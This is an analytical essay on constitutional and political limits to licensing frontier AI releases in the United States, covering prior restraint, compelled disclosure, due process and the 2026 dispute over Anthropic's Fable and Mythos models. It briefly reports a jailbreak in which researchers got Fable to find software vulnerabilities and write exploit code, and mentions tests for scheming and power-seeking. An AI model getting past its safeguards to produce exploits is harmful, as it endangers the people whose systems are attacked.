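American courts rarely strike down a requirement to get a license before building something. Since 1937 they have upheld economic regulations whenever a legislature could have had a rational reason for them. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that this need not be the legislature's actual reason. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, although the Court thought the law might often be needless and wasteful.

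Licenses to publish have a worse reputation than other kinds of license. Until 1695, England required printers to get official approval before publishing. Such a requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that forbids expression before it takes place. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, whose books trained many early American lawyers, defined liberty of the press as the absence of prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing them as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom.

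American courts have practical reasons to distrust prior restraint more than later punishment. To punish a newspaper for an article, prosecutors have to prove their case in court, and by then the public has read the article and can judge whether the prosecution is fair. A censor can block an article simply by not acting on it, and readers never find out what it said. But this argument assumes that punishment afterwards is usually good enough. Supporters of a release license deny this for published model weights, because nobody can recall them.

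The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional but has never ruled them out entirely. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

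Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint against a speculative danger, even an existential one. They therefore expect serious legal problems for any scheme to classify AI research as secret, because research papers are plainly speech. They are more optimistic about licensing models, since a licensing agency can grant permission.

### What courts demand of a licensing agency

The leading case on such agencies is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court himself, with no assurance of a quick decision. It required a film censorship system to have these safeguards:

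- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law allows the state to ban it.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief.
- The court must decide promptly.

Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike.

Courts relax these demands when a license does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, provided that officials followed standards a court could check. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have let the city leave the applicant to bring the lawsuit, partly because a business that cannot open without a license has a strong reason to sue. A frontier developer with a finished model would also have a strong reason to sue, and the money to do it.

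If a court treated the release of a model as protected speech, the suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act would come fairly close to meeting *Freedman*, because they have time limits and quick hearings. But the developer would still have to start any court case, and a judge might not consider a 45-day provisional order brief. The release license that Smith describes would put the burden of proof on the developer, contrary to *Freedman*. A standard as vague as "unacceptable risk" would be even more vulnerable.

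### Which parts of a model are speech

Dean Ball, the libertarian who accepts some control of catastrophic risks, wrote in mid-2026 that the most important legal questions in AI "all relate to the First Amendment". But in the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urges his allies to move past the slogan "code is speech". The slogan is too simple because a developer can release different things. It can publish an algorithm (a method) or source code (a program in human-readable form). It can also release the model's weights, or let customers see only the outputs, meaning what the model writes or does.

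The slogan owes much to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student. According to PBS's *Is Code Free Speech?*, the government required him to get a license to publish the algorithm, its source code and a paper explaining the algorithm. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but stressed that much other software is not expressive.

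Later that year the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its export rules and the rehearing never happened, so *Bernstein* is a persuasive example but not binding precedent.

Other appeals courts have agreed that source code can be speech, while giving the government more room to regulate what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that programmers could learn from reading the code, but reasoned that the order targeted the code's ability to unlock discs. A rule aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into a bank's computers, could rely on the same reasoning.

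The newest appeals ruling concerns files for printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a Third Circuit panel that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns*, 2026). The panel held that the company had not shown that its files were expressive. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify for protection.

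Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not the weights. Engineers write, discuss and refine the algorithms, which resemble what graduate students learn in class, and anyone who knows the programming language Python can read code written in it. The weights instruct a machine. Nobody discusses trillions of them individually, and even specialists mostly cannot say what they mean. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise treats weights as primarily instructions for machines. Mark (2025) is more cautious in the abstract published for the same research, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, claiming only that algorithms or outputs may get "some degree of protection".

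This distinction would help a licensing agency, because a company could publish a paper describing its methods while the agency controls the release of the weights. But the distinction depends partly on what people can read, and if researchers learned to interpret weights well, they might use them to explain ideas to one another, as Bernstein used source code. The Third Circuit's test also depends on the purpose of a release. A university laboratory that publishes weights with a paper so that others can check its results could point to an expressive use more easily than a company that ships them as a product.

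An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have "a clear claim to treatment as a form of pure speech", because of how developers make them and what they are made of. Mark and Scher consider a similar objection by comparing a model with a skyscraper. An architect's plans are expressive but the elevator shafts and fire exits are not, and a city can regulate the fire exits. A critic can answer that a language model has no separate, non-expressive part, since its function is to produce language.

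### Words without a speaker

Most customers send questions to the developer's computers and get back text without ever receiving the weights, so a release license mainly affects their access to outputs. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) quotes that line and warns that if she is right, the government could dictate what models may output and even what they must output.

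The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating anything. He still thinks the First Amendment applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates listening or tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers. Mark and Scher do not think a model has speech rights, but they would protect text that a person uses a model to produce because they see it as an amplified form of that person's speech. They also take listeners' rights seriously, since the Supreme Court decided in 1965 that Americans had a right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

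These positions are closer than they look. Their proponents could all condemn an order requiring models to praise the president, because it would interfere with what people can read and write. They disagree more about a safety license, which might delay a useful tool without favoring any opinion.

Courts would then ask whether the license depends on what the model says. If it does, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Otherwise they would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a rule that fits it reasonably well. Mark and Scher think that tests for conduct such as scheming or seeking power could pass as neutral, but that tests for help with biological weapons would probably count as regulating content. They also admit that safety training sometimes changes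 a model's political slant, so a test about pathogens could affect what the model says about elections.

They expect that a rule against help with pathogens has a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. Their main precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because that law covered only help given in coordination with listed groups, and a developer that releases a model to the public is not coordinating with any terrorist.

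A license to train a model may be easier to defend than a license to release one, because a company in the middle of a training run has not published anything, but only if a model is not much like a novel. A law requiring a license to write novels would be unconstitutional even if nobody had finished one.

### Being made to publish

Laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to speak rather than preventing them from speaking, but the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts normally apply strict scrutiny when the government dictates what someone must say, but use a more lenient standard for commercial speech.

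The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which allowed Ohio to require a lawyer to state in his advertisements that clients who lost might owe court costs. He had advertised only that they would owe no legal fees. Most disclosure laws pass this test, which requires the compelled statement to be factual and uncontroversial, to reasonably serve a legitimate public purpose and not to be unduly burdensome. The stricter *Central Hudson* test (1980) for commercial speech requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

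Since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices about abortion, companies have had more success arguing that a disclosure is controversial. Courts have rejected warnings that acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate might cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A required warning about AI takeover would face the same problem. *Zauderer* still supports required disclosures of plain facts. In *Fresenius Med. Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a Ninth Circuit panel approved a rule that patients receiving help with insurance costs must be told about their coverage options, but held that the rule could not be separated from unconstitutional parts of the same statute.

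California's laws have produced most of the rulings that matter for AI companies. All those in the table are preliminary.

| Law | What companies must disclose | How the court classified it | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How social media companies handle hate speech, misinformation and similar material | Noncommercial speech | No (2024) |
| Age-Appropriate Design Code | Risks that online services pose to children, and plans to reduce them | Noncommercial speech | No (2024) |
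| AB 2013 | A summary of the data used to train an AI system | Commercial speech | Not blocked; on appeal (March 2026) |
| SB 253, own emissions | Greenhouse gases from a company's operations and the energy it buys | Commercial speech | Yes (November 2026) |
| SB 253, other emissions | Greenhouse gases from suppliers, customers and others | Noncommercial speech | No (November 2026) |
| SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change | Noncommercial speech | No (November 2026) |

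The AB 2013 case is the first direct test of an AI transparency law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so in March 2026. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that buyers could use the summaries to compare models, for example by checking whether a model was trained on suitable medical data. He found nothing in the law intended to change what xAI's models say. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* except to misleading advertisements. He also thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

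The company appealed, and as of November 28, Popular AI had found no published decision (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. Not all free-speech advocates side with the company. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free expression, filed a brief describing how transparency laws can help people make informed decisions (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

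The climate ruling of November 9, 2026, offers more evidence of how a challenge to SB 53 might go. The Ninth Circuit let the state require figures for companies' own emissions but blocked the reports on financial risk (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority approved the figures because they were facts about a company's own operations that investors could use, but objected that the risk reports would make companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question".

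Reports on training compute, ownership and accidents resemble reports on a company's own emissions. Summaries of catastrophic risk look more like the climate-risk reports, or the child-safety reports that the court blocked in 2024. Those child-safety reports were meant for the state's attorney general rather than the public, so courts might still block risk assessments that go only to an agency. A frontier AI framework is harder to classify. It describes the company's own plans, and the judges who blocked AB 587's reports suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. But a developer cannot explain how it assesses catastrophic risk without taking some position on what could cause a catastrophe.

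Frontier safety laws are also vulnerable under these tests because judges have approved disclosures that help buyers or investors make choices, whereas SB 53 mainly protects people who might never use a model or own shares in its developer. To get the more lenient treatment, the state might have to emphasize the law's benefits to buyers and investors, even though protecting the public is its main purpose.

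### When a developer has something to lose

A developer whose model is not speech still has the right to due process. The government must usually provide notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before it takes someone's property. A developer can demand these protections only if it already has a legal interest that the government is taking away.

The Supreme Court set the rule in 1972, when it held that David Roth, a professor whose one-year contract a state university declined to renew, had no right to a hearing. He had hoped to stay but had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job. A company applying for its first license could also have no right to a hearing, unless the law entitles it to a license if it passes published tests.

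A company that already holds a license is better protected. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first giving him a hearing on whether he might be at fault. How thorough a hearing must be depends on how much the person stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, and how much additional procedure would burden the public. For a frontier model, the first two considerations favor a thorough hearing, because training is expensive and safety tests are immature. But in an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as they do when they seize spoiled food. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow this pattern.

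Mark and Scher advise legislators to say exactly when a developer's entitlement begins, to start the approval process as early as the idea stage of a model, and to make licenses expire. This would reduce the risk of lawsuits, largely because developers would have fewer legal rights to lose. A company would still own its chips and trade secrets, whatever the licensing statute says. Mark and Scher leave open whether the Constitution would require the government to compensate companies for making that property much less valuable. Vague claims are unlikely to succeed, however. When xAI argued that AB 2013 would expose its trade secrets, the judge found that it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law*.

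Due process therefore protects applicants least when officials can refuse a license at their discretion, the kind of licensing Hayek feared most. Free-speech law limits that discretion more strictly, which is another reason developers would like courts to treat a model as speech.

### Constitutional rules can be unjust

American judges can uphold a licensing law without deciding that it is fair, because they leave most economic policy to legislators. The Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that took a source of income from opticians, even though the justices suspected the law was pointless. A license requirement for training AI models could survive for the same reason, even if it kept out every new competitor and made nobody safer.

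The reverse can also happen. A court might strike down a duty to summarize catastrophic risks because the summary contains opinions, even though the duty burdens a large developer little and may help outsiders notice a danger. By Zwolinski's three factors, publishing such a summary is a much lighter burden than needing permission to train. Yet the summary requirement could easily be harder to defend in an American court than the license, because the Constitution gives speech special protection and other business activity very little.

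American law has good reason to distrust prior restraints on speech, since a government that controls speech can hide its own mistakes. That reason applies most strongly to political speech and is much weaker when officials ask how a company guards its model weights. A critic who thinks such questions are unjust needs an argument that does not depend on how American courts classify the answers.

### Europe's more flexible test

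European judges would not have to decide first whether weights are more like a book or a machine part. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* argues that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, covers the sharing of research results and code. But Article 10 lets governments restrict expression by law when this is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety or preventing crime. It also allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints very carefully but does not forbid them.

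European Union law also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a developer could challenge a licensing requirement even if its model did not count as expression. In either case, the main dispute would be about proportionality, meaning whether the requirement achieves its purpose and limits freedom no more than necessary. This test is closer to the moral question, but it also gives judges more discretion, so a developer would find it harder to predict whether a court would uphold the requirement.

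## When a voluntary request works as a threat: release approval in the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government controlled the release of some of the world's most capable AI models without a licensing law that developers could challenge in court. Anthropic withdrew two models after the Commerce Secretary threatened it with penalties. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a launch because officials asked it to. A request is not normally coercive, but this one followed a threat to a competitor.

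### A contract dispute in February

The government was already in conflict with Anthropic. In February the company refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. He also announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

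A government that stops buying from a company may only be making it a worse offer. Telling other companies to stop dealing with the first is different because it interferes with trade between private parties.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's instruction. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case. The administration was still defending its position in court in August.

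### An order that disclaimed licensing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no timetable for releasing the model to the public.

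The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. But two clauses near the end limit the protection this gives developers. One preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export law against a model. The other prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not sue officials for making the voluntary review compulsory.

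Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory license without a statute. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review will have gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Officials who thought the review was important therefore had a reason to make refusal unattractive.

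### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organizations that defend against cyberattacks. Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

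The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. It has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Its legal basis was doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. He also treated access to a model as an export. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival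 can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out its source code.

Lutnick also cited a statute on emerging technologies. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked whether he had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the suit moot.

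The government's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign spy could also use a jailbreak.

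Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

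Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, and that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most important models, its own staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power.

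Some of those promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, and the company wanted officials to have the legal power to block unsafe models. It is therefore hard to say how much it promised because of the controls. But a company negotiating for the return of its best products is in a poor position to refuse requests.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the same day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

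Google disclosed on July 21 that it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. By then all three leading American developers had shown officials a model before its general release.

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* said the administration did not intend to publicize everything unclassified.

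Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the framework at a meeting in Washington the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On September 9, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the text. He had not done so by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

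On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control they agreed to: monitoring of each model's abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

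The accord does not rule out later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. As of early December, Congress had not passed a law on releasing frontier models.

### The administration's case

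Trump's order presents the review as cooperation that would let companies innovate without "overly burdensome regulation" while the government prepared for new security risks. Officials told Axios they acted against Anthropic because it had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked diligently for two weeks to protect national security and America's lead in AI.

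There is a good argument for acting quickly. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it while an agency was still collecting comments on a proposed rule. Officials can lift a mistaken suspension in a few weeks, but a hospital cannot easily undo a cyberattack. Officials may also have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to look for or help a developer train its model to pass.

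This argument is much stronger for the first few days of an emergency than for a permanent system. It does not explain why officials could not publish deadlines or a way to appeal, or why they singled out Fable if other models could do the same things. Frazier (2026) argues in the Cato Institute commentary *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that treating like cases alike would have meant sending letters to other developers too.

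### Was OpenAI threatened?

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was a threat under almost any theory. He wanted the company to stop doing something, told it he would impose penalties if it continued, and had the power to do so. Wertheimer would still ask whether Anthropic had a right to offer the models, and Frankfurt would doubt the pressure was irresistible.

OpenAI's case is less clear, because nobody has published a message in which officials told it what would happen if it refused. Nozick holds that coercers must communicate some consequence, but people can do that without stating it. If a gang burns down a shop and then politely asks the shopkeeper next door for money, he will understand the threat. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, which the Center for American Progress regards as an implicit threat to every developer.

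But OpenAI might have agreed for other reasons. It sells to the government, and its managers may have shared some of the officials' worries. Altman's complaint shows that the request changed the company's plans, but not why the company agreed. One way to separate these motives is to ask what OpenAI would have done if the same request had come from an advisory body with no power over it. It might have offered more testing, but it probably wouldn't have given up a public launch it had already planned.

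Whether the implied consequence was a threat also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In May, developers expected to release models when they chose, so a penalty for doing so would have left them worse off than they expected. By June 26, OpenAI could reasonably expect trouble if it released a powerful model without approval. If that expectation is the baseline, officials were offering OpenAI a way to avoid the trouble. This is a good reason not to base the baseline on predictions alone, because a government's later threats would then stop counting as threats once it had carried out the first one.

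The legal baseline is a better test. No statute required OpenAI to get approval, and the president's order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government could reply that export law was also part of the baseline, so mentioning it would only be a warning about existing law. That reply works only if export law covers people who chat with a model, which the Harvard Law Review essay questions. OpenAI was therefore probably under an implied threat, although the evidence is circumstantial and the legal question is unsettled.

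### What courts ask about informal pressure

American courts have a test for officials who apply pressure without issuing an order. It comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police, who visited distributors to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, because people do not lightly disregard officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution.

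In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to insurance. The association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit continue. They asked whether a reasonable person would understand Vullo's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Four things help judges decide:

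- the official's words and tone
- whether the official has power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned any bad consequences

For GPT-5.6, the strongest evidence of a threat is the government's power, which the Commerce Department had just used against Anthropic. OpenAI's reaction is weaker evidence, because Altman expressed disappointment rather than fear. The officials' tone is unknown, and there is no public sign that they mentioned export controls.

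Even clear proof of a threat might not be enough under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, because those cases protect speech and judges may decide that releasing a model is not speech. Officials could also say that they wanted to prevent hacking, not to suppress anyone's views. The dispute over the supply chain designation fits these cases better, because Judge Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for what it said in public.

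The cases also share a practical weakness, since a company that depends on an official's goodwill may not want to sue that official. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued rather than the distributor who gave in, and in *Vullo* the gun association sued rather than an insurer. OpenAI's customers could try suing too, but they would have to prove what officials said in private conversations they did not attend.

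### Power held in reserve

So far the argument has depended on whether somebody made a threat. That matters less in Philip Pettit's "republican" theory of freedom, which is named after a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome, not the American party. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit discusses a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. On a simple version of negative liberty, the slave is free as long as the master leaves him alone. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody could stop him.

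Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to respect the other's interests or opinions. A law can interfere with people without dominating them if they have enough control over how officials use it, for example through clear rules, elections and the right to challenge decisions. A driver who gets a speeding ticket can look up the limit and contest the ticket in court. If police could fine anyone whose driving they disliked, they would dominate drivers even in a year when they fined nobody.

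The federal review of 2026 gave officials a power similar to the police officers'. Developers did not know what a model had to do to pass, and Lutnick could change the terms of access to Mythos whenever he liked. The companies that attended the August meeting learned what the framework contained, but outsiders could not check whether officials followed it. A developer in this position has to worry about what officials want even if it never receives a letter.

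Pettit argues that if only actual interference reduced freedom, a slave could make himself freer by charming his master into leaving him alone, which seems absurd. On that view, a developer could likewise make itself freer by praising the president or dropping its objections to a military contract. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, reply that someone who has to flatter to be left alone has lost the option of speaking his mind *and* being left alone, so a careful theory of negative liberty already counts the loss. A developer might similarly lose the option of both criticizing the administration and launching on schedule.

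The two sides still disagree about whether people are unfree under an official who has unchecked power but would certainly never misuse it. Pettit thinks they are, and Carter thinks they are not. This disagreement mattered little in practice in 2026, because officials had already used their power over releases and a judge had found that the same administration had probably punished one developer for its speech.

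Pettit's theory concerns the freedom of people, and a company matters in it only because of the people it affects. On June 12 those people included Anthropic's foreign employees, who could no longer use models they may have helped to build, and customers around the world who had begun to rely on Fable.

### Would a published license law leave developers freer?

Critics with very different politics described the arrangement as licensing. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball argued that its voluntary program was really compulsory. In a June 26 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he concluded from Fable and GPT-5.6 that he had been right. At the Cato Institute, Londoño called it "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests should expect retaliation. The Center for American Progress is more worried about Trump in particular.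 It imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats.

All of these critics accept some restrictions on dangerous models. Ball and Londoño both accept limited controls on serious risks. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that he had to disclose the decision, courts could review it and Congress could override it. Third Way, a center-left think tank, goes further and wants mandatory vetting by an independent body. In its view, the government already has a standing veto over new models, and a statute would limit that power.

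The table compares the federal review with a license law that meets Hayek's conditions, under which any company that passes published tests can claim a license in court.

| | Federal review in 2026 | License law with published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a classified threshold | Those above a published threshold |
| What a model must do to pass | Known only to officials and, perhaps, some companies | Pass the published tests |
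| How long a delay can last | No fixed limit on export controls | Until a deadline set by law |
| What a refused developer can do | Negotiate, or bring an uncertain lawsuit | Appeal to a court that can order the license |
| Whether officials can change the terms | Yes, as Lutnick reserved the right to do | Only by changing the rules publicly |

The license law is clearly better for developers by Pettit's standard. If freedom means only the absence of interference, that is less certain, because every covered model would have to wait for approval. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview, so a license that took 30 days would have delayed it longer than the informal request did. But a company can plan for a known 30-day wait before it advertises a product, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable for 19 days when people were already using it.

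Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their most sensitive tests classified but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. That would be an improvement, but a developer that failed a secret test would still need a judge with access to the evidence.

A badly written license law could be worse than what happened in 2026. If officials could refuse any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", every developer would have to wait for approval and would still depend on the officials' goodwill. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later use the same power to restrict speech.

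Congress would also have to limit the government's other powers, such as export controls and supply chain designations. Otherwise, a developer could pass every test a licensing agency set, receive its license, and still get another letter under those powers. The Center for American Progress therefore wants its safeguards to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever law officials use. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, likewise warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

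### The power that developers hold

Pettit's test also applies to private companies. Anthropic decides which organizations may use Mythos, and in June it described the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A hospital that Anthropic excluded had no equivalent product to buy and no right to an explanation. Ordinary users of Fable were in a similar but less serious position. Anthropic's filters blocked some of their harmless requests, and it kept their data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

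Competition limits this power, because a programmer who dislikes Fable's filters can switch to another developer's model. It does not protect people who might suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, since they cannot avoid the risk by closing an account. Pettit counts negligent harm as interference, as well as intended harm, so he should worry about the power a company has over strangers when it can carelessly expose them to serious danger without answering to anyone.

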